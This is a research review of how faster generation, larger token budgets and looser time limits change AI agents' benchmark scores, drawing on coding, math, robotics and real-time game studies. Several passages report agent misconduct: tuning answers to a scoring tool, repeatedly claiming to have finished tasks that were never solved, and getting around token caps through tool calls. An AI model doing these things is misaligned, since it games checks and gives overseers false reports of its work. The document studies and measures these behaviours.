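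This tool is stronger than most real verifiers because it uses the actual test answers. An agent could tune its answer to the score, but that seemed to happen in only 4.4% of runs, and excluding those runs changed the results little. Using the tool also lengthened the middle Qwen model's average run from 346 seconds to 453, so a speedup could help an agent fit in better checks under a tight deadline.

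Good feedback did not correct every mistake. On the astronomy questions, the language model alone scored 97%, but the agents used the weaker specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%. With the scoring tool, the middle Qwen model improved only from 71% to 73%. The scores showed that its answers were poor, yet it seldom tried answering the questions itself.

### Larger token budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides the technical results behind much of AISI's summary. The researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and the harness summarized older parts of a run when the context grew too long. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers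 were right and five without.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
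| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems. The budgets also grew by very different factors. If the gain were the same for every doubling, each doubling would add about 3.5 points on FrontierMath and 1.9 on Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large added almost nothing.

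AISI reports larger gains, about 25% on the two software benchmarks, because its comparison starts at 1 million tokens. The usual budgets for those benchmarks are well above that. The same speedup could therefore help a coding agent a great deal under a tight time limit and hardly at all under a generous one.

The right number of submissions also varied. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions raised success on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when it didn't. The 9-point figure overstates the practical gain, because a run without feedback received credit if any of its submissions was correct, and in practice somebody would have to pick the right one.

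Most of these models stopped producing new answers before they ran out of tokens. The harness ended a run after three equivalent submissions in a row. Without feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of the runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third used up the whole budget. If a model keeps giving the same answer, a faster server would only let it repeat that answer sooner.

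Newer models gained more from large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They also used tokens more efficiently on four of the six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, but this contributed less. Extra tokens help little unless a model can recover from its errors and keep making progress. AISI measures the effect on a set of short cybersecurity tasks by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Faster generation alone could allow twenty times as many steps only if tools took less than 5% of the agent's time.

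Newer models also gained less from dividing the budget among independent attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, and counted the ten as a success if any was right. On average, the ten short runs did much better on HealthBench (78% against 50%) and Humanity's Last Exam (61% against 42%), where a single attempt is short. On the other benchmarks, they were ahead only near the largest budgets, and by only 3 to 6 points. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run, even though the scoring assumed a perfect judge for the ten short ones.

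## Benchmark results when speed or time limits change

An experimenter would directly measure how a speedup affects benchmark scores by serving the same model weights at several speeds, with the same harness, tasks and time limit for every run. The tools would always run at their normal speed. Any consistent difference in scores would then come from the speed of generation.

No published study appears to have run this test on coding or other tasks that wait for the agent. Existing experiments simulate changes in speed, change the time limit, or compare models and harnesses that differ in more than speed. How much they show about speedups depends on what else changed.

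The test would not be hard to set up, because a fast server can imitate a slow one by delaying its replies. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, did this to prepare for a competition between coding agents built on Google's Gemma models, because the competition's hardware was slower than Nguyen's rented machine. Nguyen made each call take 0.15 + 0.032c + 0.0007n seconds, where c is the number of tokens generated and n is the number of new tokens in the prompt. A call that reads 2,000 new tokens and writes 1,000 then takes about 34 seconds. Changing 0.032 to 0.016 would imitate a server that generates tokens twice as fast, and the same call would take about 18 seconds. Running one agent under both settings with the same time limit would isolate the effect of generation speed.

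Faster generation changes results only when the time limit is tight enough to cut the agent off. Nguyen calculates that an agent generating 35 tokens per second for eight minutes per task can produce at most about 17,000 tokens, even if its tools take no time. A smaller Gemma model generates 2.8 times as fast as the largest and rarely reaches the same limit, so speeding it up further would probably change little.

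The experimenter would also need many runs at each speed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a software engineering benchmark and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. That variation could easily hide a real three-point gain from doubling the speed.

### Simulated speeds

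*RoboClock* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a clean test. It gave models 60 simulated robotics tasks with time constraints, such as pressing an emergency stop within seconds of a warning. In one experiment, the researchers assumed speeds from 35 to 3,000 tokens per second, divided the length of each reply by the assumed speed, and let that much time pass in the simulation before the robot acted. The weights and the harness stayed the same.

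GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 5.7% at the lowest generation speed to 18.0% at the highest. The gains shrank above 1,000 tokens per second, as its success rate approached the 19.0% it achieved when the simulation paused during generation. A weaker model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, stayed near zero at every speed. Slow replies were not its main problem, since it succeeded only 5.8% of the time even with the simulation paused.

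In these tasks, unlike in a coding task, the world keeps changing while the model generates. A faster reply can help by arriving in time to react, even if the agent takes no extra steps. The closest evidence for extra steps comes from tasks with repeated jobs, such as restocking a ball feeder. In those tasks, an 86-fold speedup increased the number of completed jobs by 67%, from 55 to 92. The robot's arm moved no faster than before, which limits the gain just as a slow compiler limits a coding agent.

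*Realtime-Bench* (2026) uses a similar method for interactive tasks. It advances simulated time by a fixed amount for each generated token and tests different amounts. Rescaling generation time while leaving tool time unchanged, as Ma and colleagues do, could test a coding agent in the same way under a fixed time limit.

### Longer windows on Terminal-Bench

For coding agents, the best evidence comes from changing the time limit. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 command-line tasks. Each task's author set its time limit according to the resources they had used. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repaired defects in 28 of the tasks to produce version 2.1, then examined how the time limits affected scores.

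At the standard limits, more than half of all failed runs timed out. The share was 68% for agents using Claude Code and 18% for those using Google's Gemini CLI, though these harnesses also ran different models. The tests grade whatever work the agent has left when time runs out, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed. The runs that timed out and failed would not necessarily have succeeded with more time.

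Buchanan and colleagues gave a subset of the agents up to 32 times the standard time limit. At the longest limit, few runs timed out except those of the small Qwen 3.5 models, but many tasks remained unsolved. Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B solved more tasks as the limit grew, but leveled off below the stronger models. The standard time limit therefore explained only part of the gap between these three models and the stronger ones.

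With GPT-5.4 at the standard time limits, OpenAI's Codex harness scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic harness. Longer limits closed most of that gap. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that Codex's advantage came mostly from speed rather than capability.

"Speed" here means the time an agent needs to finish a task, which depends on more than how fast the model generates tokens. One harness may finish sooner because it needs fewer model calls or wastes less time between them. So the result shows that the standard limit penalized the slower harness, but not how much faster generation would have helped it catch up. If tools took even 4% of the time, no generation speedup could reproduce the longest window, because the agent could take at most 25 times as many steps as before.

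A quicker harness doesn't always score higher under a time limit. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on engineering tasks with a 210-minute limit, both in their makers' harnesses and in a simple one, mini-SWE-agent. Both models finished sooner in their makers' harnesses but solved fewer tasks on the first attempt than in mini-SWE-agent. Only mini-SWE-agent had a step cap, which should have put it at a disadvantage.

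Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% at the standard time limits, according to the summary page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. Anthropic reported 92.1% with limits of four hours, roughly four times the original, but it also used repaired versions of the tasks. In Buchanan and colleagues' comparison, the repairs alone shifted individual scores by up to 12 points, so the ten-point difference can't be attributed to the longer limits.

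### Fast and slow models over three hours

Li and colleagues tested 15 models on their benchmark of 77 longer tasks, allowing three hours per task. A verifier scored the work from 0 to 1 every half hour, and a task counted as solved at 0.95. The median successful run took 57 minutes, and 42% of the solutions came after the first hour.

Tencent's model hy4 had the slowest steps, at 141 seconds each, but it solved tasks in a median of 58 steps, compared with 68 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It completed fewer than 80 steps in the full three hours, so it had little room for errors. With a one-hour limit, it would have fallen from fourth overall to ninth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro would have fallen from eighth to thirteenth.

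At the other extreme, MiniMax M3 took only 23 seconds per step but needed a median of 218 steps to solve a task. Its typical solution therefore took roughly an hour and a half, even though its steps were six times as fast as hy4's.

The paper's averages give a rough estimate of how a speedup would have affected hy4. The model made about 79 calls per task and took 103 minutes to answer them, or 78 seconds per call. If each step contained one call, the other 63 seconds of the step went to commands and other delays. At double speed, a step would take 102 seconds, and hy4 would complete about 106 steps in three hours instead of 77. With instant generation, the 58 steps of a typical solution would still take about an hour. A much faster server would therefore have helped hy4 under a one-hour limit, but a typical solution would still have taken most or all of the hour.

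Speed also doesn't explain why GPT-6 Astra came first. When Li and colleagues compared the models after 50 steps each, however long those steps took, Astra had solved 22 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14, and no other model had solved more than 10. That comparison still doesn't account for how much text each model generates per step.

The fastest models also tended to claim too early that they had finished. Astra and Sol made their first claim after a median of 7 and 8 minutes, respectively. On tasks they never solved, they claimed success an average of 24 and 17 times, and MiniMax M3 did so 58 times. Several slower models, including hy4, often waited 1.5 to 2.5 hours before their first claim. Across all models, 92% of claims came from runs that never passed.

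Faster steps only partly explain the early claims. At its average pace, Astra could have taken at most about 18 steps in seven minutes, while hy4 takes about 38 in an hour and a half. Running hy4 faster would make its first claim come sooner, but there is no reason to expect it to claim success after fewer steps.

Li and colleagues' harness checked each claim and sent the agent back to work if the claim was false. The median solution took Astra 24 minutes, so a harness that accepted Astra's first claim would probably have ended many runs that later succeeded.

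Scores could also fall during longer runs. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes, and 54 of these runs lasted until the time limit. Most of the declines were in games and puzzles, where later moves can spoil a good position or overwrite a useful result. Improvement was far more common. Of the 693 runs with a score at 30 minutes, 267 had gained more than 0.05 by the end, and 60 had gone from unsolved to solved. Extra steps would therefore usually help on these tasks, although a faster server would also let an agent damage its work sooner.

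### Removing the limits altogether

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, ran 13 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the benchmark's time and memory limits and again without them. They used the same basic harness, with small adjustments for each model family, and ran each model five times on every task. They summarize the gain from removing the limits as 5 to 10 points, but the gains in their detailed results vary more widely. The gains in the table are calculated from their unrounded scores.

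| Model | Score with limits | Score without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7% | 74.2% | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 72.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 79.1% | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.2% | 54.8% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8% | 73.7% | 4.9 |
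| Grok 4.2 | 52.4% | 56.4% | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

The average gain is 5.6 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the order of the models in the table and the smallest gains are not reliable. Still, the limits could affect which model looked better. GPT-5.2 scored 6 points below GPT-5.2-codex with the limits and about 1 point above it without them.

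Most of the improvement came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly timed out under the limits. Gupta and colleagues name five. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired the benchmark, they raised the memory limit on three of those five and the time limit on only one. Some of the gain may therefore have come from extra memory, which a faster model would not provide.

The experiment suggests an upper bound on the benefit of faster generation, because no speedup can give an agent more time than removing the limit would. For these models and tasks, even a very large speedup would probably have added no more than about 5.6 points on average. A harder benchmark or a tighter limit could leave more room for improvement.

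### Delays outside the model

The time limit includes delays unrelated to the agent's decisions. Gupta and colleagues found two common sources of these delays in their logs. An experimenter who runs many tasks at once can exceed the model provider's per-minute limits on tokens and requests, so calls wait, fail and have to start again. Tasks that share a machine also share its internet connection, so each one takes longer to download the software it needs.

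The agent in the earlier example spends 60 seconds generating and 40 seconds using tools on each step. If one call in ten hangs for two minutes before the harness retries, each step takes an average of 12 seconds longer, and the agent completes 32 steps in an hour instead of 36. Doubling the generation speed would raise that to about 44 steps, compared with 51 if no calls hung.

A busy server can also generate more slowly. In one laboratory test, *Late but Valuable* (2026) found that generation speed per request fell from 39 to 18 tokens per second as the load rose. The same slowdown would leave the example agent with 21 steps instead of 36. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how an overloaded server pushes calls past the harness's timeout, which creates more demand and worsens the overload.

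*ARE* (2025), which tests agents on time-sensitive tasks, reports that scores fell when providers restricted the rate of requests, but omits those scores because nobody could reproduce them. The paper also includes a mode in which every action takes exactly one simulated second, to separate the model's decisions from its speed.

One way to reduce waiting is to let the model send several commands at once. Gupta and colleagues found that this helped Gemini and Grok, but Claude models reasoned more in each turn, which used up some of the time saved. Changing the harness to save time also changes the policy, so its effect can't be used to estimate the effect of running the same policy faster.

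Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) varied the processor and memory allowances of the computers on which agents run their commands, but not the time limits or the speed of the model. The Claude model, the harness and the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks stayed the same. Across six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended allowances to no limits on processor or memory use, the success rate rose by 6 points.

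Going from strict enforcement to three times the recommended resources cut the share of runs that failed for technical reasons from 5.8% to 2.1%, but it barely changed the success rate, because most of those runs would have failed anyway. Removing the cap entirely raised the success rate by almost 4 more percentage points. Anthropic attributes this increase to approaches that need a lot of resources, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive tests.

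More processing power can also make commands finish sooner, which leaves time for more steps, but the experiment did not measure that separately. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its model servers responded more slowly when traffic was heavy. That would be a natural experiment on speed, with the weights and harness fixed, but Anthropic did not measure the effect.

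### Converting extra time into extra speed

Together, these experiments give good evidence that a score under a tight time limit partly measures speed. A model can rank lower because its steps are slow, a harness can score 20 points lower than it does with more time, and server delays can use up part of an agent's allotted time. The experiments do not show that faster generation would bring the same gains as a longer time limit.

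For most agents, faster generation would add fewer steps than a proportionally longer time limit, because their tools don't speed up. In Li and colleagues' runs, the agent that spent 76% of its time waiting for the model would need generation about 2.9 times as fast to take as many steps as it would in twice the time. For the agent that spent 48%, no generation speedup would be enough. An agent that sees its deadline may also plan differently when the limit changes, as in OWE-Bench's time sweep.

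Which agent looks more efficient can depend on whether tokens or minutes are counted. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a Qwen model working alone on competition mathematics with the same model in the OpenCode harness. With the harness, the model used 24.6% fewer output tokens but took 49.6% longer. Leaving aside the accuracy of its answers, it would look better under a token limit and worse under a time limit.

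Benchmark organizers have usually tried to make comparisons fair by enforcing the same time limits, although this doesn't equalize serving speed. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes how the organizers asked the makers of an agent called OB-1 to resubmit results with the correct limits. They did, and OB-1 returned to first place.

More recently, the organizers have made the time limits much looser, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task. The strongest models now rarely or never run out of time, so a faster server should have little effect on their scores unless they use the time limit to decide how long to work. The benchmark now better measures what the models can eventually do, though it is less useful for predicting what they can finish in an hour.

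## When the world does not wait for the agent

The address on a letter stays the same while a mail sorter handles it, but a driver's or trader's situation keeps changing while they decide what to do. A faster agent in a changing situation can therefore use the time it saves in more than one way.

Suppose an agent supervises a machine. At 100 tokens per second, it reads the sensors at second 0, writes 800 tokens of reasoning and acts at second 8. At double speed, it could

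- write the same 800 tokens and act at second 4,
- wait until second 4, read the sensors then, write 800 tokens and act at second 8 on newer information, or
- write 1,600 tokens and act at second 8.

Only writing 1,600 tokens adds deliberation. The agent can also split the speedup. If it reads the sensors at second 2 and writes 1,000 tokens, it acts at second 7, one second sooner. Its readings are then five seconds old instead of eight, and it has deliberated for 200 more tokens.

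A policy that always writes 800 tokens will act at second 4. If it runs in a loop, it will then read the sensors again, so it will act more often and on fresher readings, but no single decision will get more thought.

### Fresher decisions

*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) measures the value of fresh decisions by simulating applications that keep following a model's latest answer until a newer one arrives. In one, a customer reads out card details during a support call, and the model has to tell the software when to pause the recording. If the right decision changes every ten seconds and each answer takes two, the application follows an outdated decision 20% of the time, even if the model never makes a mistake. Doubling the model's speed cuts this to 10% without any extra deliberation.

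When timing was ignored, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort made the correct decision 99.9% of the time. But when new information arrived every 0.5 to 8 seconds, the application followed a correct decision only 49.5% of the time on average, because Astra typically took 2.35 seconds to answer. Jev, a model designed for quick decisions, took 0.23 seconds. Its answers were correct only 62.4% of the time, but the application followed a correct decision 58.5% of the time.

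Lin and Wang also re-timed the recorded answers to simulate different intervals between updates. With eight seconds between updates, Astra's score rose to 87.5%, well ahead of Jev's 61.6%. As with the mail sorter, a slower world is equivalent to a faster machine, so Astra would also score 87.5% with updates every two seconds if its whole response time, including network delays, fell to a quarter. Since the answers are the same, all of that gain would come from their being less out of date when they arrive.

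Turning off a model's reasoning also makes its answers fresher, but unlike a speedup, it lowers accuracy. For GPT-5.6 Terra, accuracy with timing ignored fell from 95.8% to 81.9%, but the share of time spent on a right decision still rose from 52.1% to 55.5%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, accuracy fell by half, and the share of time spent on a right decision fell from 45.5% to 30.9%.

### When the best answers come late

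*Late but Valuable* simulates laboratory decisions in which a model must accept or reject a sample before the next process step. If the model answers late, the laboratory's software rejects the sample by default. The evidence is complete and the deadline is fixed, so a faster model gains by fitting in more thought before the deadline.

The simulation allows exact calculation of the probability p that a sample is good, given the measurements. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns nothing. (Removing the sample subtracts a tiny amount either way.) Accepting is therefore worth 2p − 1 on average. Regret is the value of the best action minus the value of the chosen one. If p is 0.9, accepting is worth 0.8, so rejecting the sample has a regret of 0.8.

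With time ignored, Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average regret of 0.268 over 1,200 decisions when it answered directly and 0.057 when it could reason first. In this part of the study, the model could also ask for more work on the sample. Without reasoning, it often did so when no time was left, and avoiding this mistake accounted for much of the improvement. Higher reasoning settings brought no further detectable improvement.

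In a new set of accept-or-reject decisions, reasoning improved the average result by 0.123 points when the model had a 60-second deadline, but by only 0.005 points when the deadline was 2.1 seconds.

To find out why, the researchers recorded answers to another 1,200 decisions under a 60-second limit and checked which ones would have met a 2.1-second deadline. With reasoning switched on, 45% would have met it. On average, those answers were worth 0.05 more than rejecting the sample, while the late ones were worth 0.25 more than rejecting it. With this setting, the model could choose how much to reason, and 96% of the on-time answers contained no reasoning. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning were worth 0.53 more than rejecting, but none would have arrived in time.

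This pattern makes it misleading to multiply the share of answers on time by the average value of an answer. Let T be 1 if an answer is on time and 0 if it is late, and let v be its gain over the fallback. If every answer is valid, the product overstates the gain that the deadline lets through by

−Cov(T, v) = t(1 − t)(v_late − v_on),

where t is the share on time, and v_late and v_on are the average gains of late and punctual answers. (If some answers are invalid, the formula applies to the valid ones, and the result is multiplied by their share.)

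For example, suppose answers gain 0.2 on average and half arrive on time. Multiplying the two gives 0.1. But if the on-time answers gain 0.05 and the late ones would have gained 0.35, the actual gain is only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The product is too high by 0.075, which is the on-time share times the late share times the difference in gain (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3).

With the same numbers, if faster generation made every answer arrive on time, the number of punctual answers would double, but the gain would rise eightfold, from 0.025 to 0.2.

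For Haiku's recorded answers, the product was 0.073 and the actual gain was 0.023. Direct answers gained about 0.048, so the model did better without reasoning under this deadline. In a repeat with 300 new decisions, late answers were again worth more than on-time ones (0.21 against 0.07), but reasoning did slightly better than answering directly, though the difference could be due to chance. It is also unclear from the records how much of the late answers' value came from the reasoning, because the model may have reasoned longest about the samples where a good answer mattered most.

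The paper also tested Claude Opus 5.5 at its standard speed and with faster output at twice the price per token. On a set of decisions with extra hard cases, the standard version's answers would have gained 0.454 with no deadline, but gained only 0.047 within 2.1 seconds. Claude Sonnet 5.5, answering directly, gained 0.284 in that time. With deadlines of four seconds or more, the faster Opus did best of any configuration tested, though with a ten-second deadline the standard version was within 0.02 of it.

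### One model on a quiet and a busy server

The closest thing to a direct test of speed with unchanged weights is the paper's server experiment, which slowed a model by increasing its server's load. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor, sent it either 8 or 56 requests at once, and required answers within 45 seconds of the start of the burst. The table shows the results for answers with reasoning.

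| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total output of the server | 140 tokens/s | 438 tokens/s |
| Generation speed of each answer | 35.8 tokens/s | 17.4 tokens/s |
| Delay before the first token | 2.1 s | 10.0 s |
| Tokens that fit before the deadline | about 1,500 | about 600 |
| Answers on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |

The number of tokens that fit is the generation speed multiplied by the time left after the first token appears. Halving the speed alone would have cut that number from about 1,500 to 750, and the later start accounts for the rest of the drop. Since answers averaged about 1,400 tokens, a typical one fit on the quiet server but not on the busy one. Direct answers, at only seven tokens, were always on time.

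Total output tripled even as almost all of the reasoned answers became useless. The drop in punctual answers was so large partly because the 45-second deadline fell between the average answer times, which were 39 seconds on the quiet server and 87 on the busy one. The experiment also tested single answers rather than a loop. A late answer left the laboratory with only the fallback, whereas a coding agent that runs out of time may still have a partial repair from earlier steps.

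### Games that keep moving

Games can test the same trade-off over many decisions. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses three: crossing a busy road, steering a snake toward apples that soon disappear, and cooking with a partner who keeps moving. Time is measured in tokens, and the game advances one step each time the model generates a set number of them, from 4,000 to 32,000. Raising that number from 4,000 to 32,000 is equivalent to making the model eight times as fast.

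An agent that planned several moves ahead, and reasoned for as long as it needed, scored 0.05 out of 1 at the slowest equivalent speed and 0.92 at the fastest. Its policy was fixed, and the gain came from carrying out plans that were less out of date, not from reasoning longer about each one. In one slow run, the snake kept moving while the model reasoned, then followed an outdated plan into a wall.

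A second agent gave a short answer at every step. Extra speed made little difference because its answers already arrived in time. It scored 0.89 on easy levels but only 0.15 on hard ones, where a greedy move could trap the snake several steps later.

Wen and colleagues then ran two models side by side. One planned without interruption, while the other read the unfinished plan and chose a move at every step. The pair scored 0.58 at the slowest speed and 0.50 on the hard levels, far better than either agent alone under the conditions where it did worst.

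Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a single small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide when to think and when to move. They compared it with a version trained in games that wait for the agent, and with one that had to stop reasoning and move at every game step. The table shows how often each version failed or won on a road-crossing task it had not trained on.

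| Agent | Tokens per game step | Hit before it acted | Made a fatal move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in games that wait | 50 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | 400 | 50.8% | 0.0% | 49.2% |
| Forced to move at every step | 50 | 0.0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| | 400 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Trained to choose when to move | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |
| | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |

Going from 50 to 400 tokens per step is again like an eightfold speedup, and all three agents benefit. The agent trained in games that wait gets out of the way of cars more often. The agent that must move at every step thinks longer before each move, so it makes far fewer fatal moves. The agent that chooses when to move improves in both ways. These results are only a rough guide to how speed affects a fixed policy, because Schneider and colleagues trained the last two agents for the pace at which they tested them.

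### Where quick play won and where deeper thought did

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6.1 Sol in six games, including Mario and Tetris. Jev took about half a second per response and Sol about 19 seconds. When the games paused for each response, Sol did better in five of the six. When the games kept running, Sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5.

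Quick responses were not enough to play well, though. A 27-billion-parameter decision model had the best average in the running games, 16.6, even though it was slower than eight of the nine others of its type. It still answered in under a second, so its better judgment came with little delay.

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the best balance between speed and quality differed between trading and fighting games. They used Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and precisions, so the weights were not fixed. Their trading simulation used one day's prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares and gave faster traders better prices. A 14-billion-parameter model earned 17.2% with 16-bit weights, taking 1.3 seconds per decision, and 23.1% with 8-bit weights, taking 0.8 seconds. Since 8-bit weights usually reduce quality only slightly, most of that gain probably came from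 trading sooner. The faster 7-billion-parameter model often misjudged the market, so it lost 3.3% at 0.62 seconds per decision and 12.9% at 0.39 seconds.

In the fighting game Street Fighter, a 3-billion-parameter model that responded in about 0.2 seconds beat larger, slower models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model responded in 0.14 seconds but played worse. The game can carry out only about five actions per second, so responding in less than 0.2 seconds doesn't help. A faster model could gain only by using the spare time to think.

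Whether people or agents do better also depends on the task. In *Realtime-Bench*, people succeeded in 72% of the games, compared with 32% for the best agent. People acted about once every 0.9 seconds, while the agents took roughly 3 to 11 seconds. On web tasks such as bidding in a live auction, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and people only 7%, perhaps because people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. On those tasks, the agent's ability to understand detailed instructions mattered more than quick reactions.

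On the same benchmark, more reasoning can help one model and hurt another at the same speed. With the clock paused, higher reasoning effort helped all six models compared. When every 64 tokens cost one second, higher effort lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. *Gaia2* (2026), which tests assistants in a simulated consumer environment, found that GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on time-sensitive tasks.

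### The same agent at several speeds

*AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied only speed in a full agent loop, using the same kind of simulated generation speeds as *RoboClock*. The table shows the percentage of 80 browser games won. With so few games, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

| Model and reasoning effort | 10 tokens/s | 50 tokens/s | 200 tokens/s | Clock paused |
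|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 36.3% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 31.3% | 46.3% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 55.0% | 61.3% | 63.8% | 66.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 55.0% | 68.8% | 66.3% | 71.3% |

All four configurations won more games at higher speeds, although the gains leveled off above about 100 tokens per second. Each game had a limit of 100 model calls, so a faster agent could not add steps indefinitely.

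At 10 tokens per second, Opus did slightly better with low effort than with high effort, but at 200 it did much better with high effort. Keeping the low setting through this twentyfold speedup would add 12.5 points, and also switching to high effort would bring the total gain to 26 points. With the setting unchanged, the speedup mainly lets the agent act sooner and on fresher information, whereas switching to high effort changes the policy and uses part of the saved time for deliberation.

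Speed mattered less for GPT-6.1 Sol partly because the AutoPILOT harness lets it write a short program that reads the screen and keeps playing on its own, acting about every 0.4 seconds. Slow generation delays the start of a working program but doesn't slow the program's reactions. With VISTA, a harness that gets at most one action from each model call, Sol at low effort won only 38.8% of the games at 200 tokens per second, less than it won with AutoPILOT at 10 tokens per second.

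Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol deliberate between games instead of during them. Sol studied Jev's failures, tested alternatives in paused copies of the games and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.5 to 24.2, without any calls to Sol during play. No game was running while Sol worked, so a faster Sol would only have produced the same instructions sooner.

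## Limits written in seconds, steps, tokens or money

Sol could study Jev's failures without a deadline, but operators usually limit an agent's work. The effect of a speedup depends on the unit of the limit.

Take the agent that spends 60 seconds generating and 40 seconds using tools on each step. Suppose it generates 50 tokens per second, or 3,000 per step, at the $20 per million output tokens that Anthropic's *Pricing* lists for Claude Opus 5.5. In an hour it completes 36 steps and writes 108,000 tokens, which cost $2.16 if only generated text counts. An operator could stop it at that point with a limit in any of five units. If the model then runs four times as fast, a step takes 60/4 + 40 = 55 seconds, and the limits no longer agree:

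| Limit | Steps at the original speed | Steps at four times the speed | Tokens at four times the speed | Time at four times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 36 | 65 | 195,000 | 60 min |
| 36 steps | 36 | 36 | 108,000 | 33 min |
| 108,000 generated tokens | 36 | 36 | 108,000 | 33 min |
| The arithmetic needed for 108,000 tokens | 36 | 36 | 108,000 | 33 min |
| $2.16, if the price stays the same | 36 | 36 | 108,000 | 33 min |
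| $2.16, if the faster service costs double | 36 | 18 | 54,000 | 16.5 min |

Only the limit in seconds lets the faster agent take more steps. If the provider charges double for speed, a limit in dollars lets the agent take half as many steps as it would at normal speed.

### What each limit leaves open

A cap of 36 steps doesn't limit the length of a step. With a fixed policy, the average length stays the same, but an operator who sees replies arrive four times as fast may raise the model's effort setting. At 12,000 tokens each, generation again takes 60 seconds per step, and the run takes an hour. The agent still stops after 36 steps, but it has written 432,000 tokens instead of 108,000.

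A token cap would prevent that, but it wouldn't limit tool use. A 20-token command can list a folder or start a ten-hour training run. Wiedmann and colleagues note that their time limit mostly restricted how much code the agents could run, which a token cap would not have done.

An agent can also get around a token cap by calling a language model from inside one of its tools, unless the harness counts those calls. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into reusable programs that take few resources to run, counts them. Each agent gets ten hours and 5 million tokens. An output token counts twice as much as a new input token, and an input token that the server has already processed and stored counts a tenth as much as a new one. Rereading 60,000 stored tokens therefore uses as much of the budget as writing 3,000 new ones.

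A compute cap limits arithmetic operations, so moving the same calculation to a faster chip doesn't change how many steps the agent can take. Speculative decoding reduces that number, because the large model also processes proposed tokens that it then rejects. If it processes five tokens for every three it keeps, the example agent reaches its cap after about 21 steps instead of 36.

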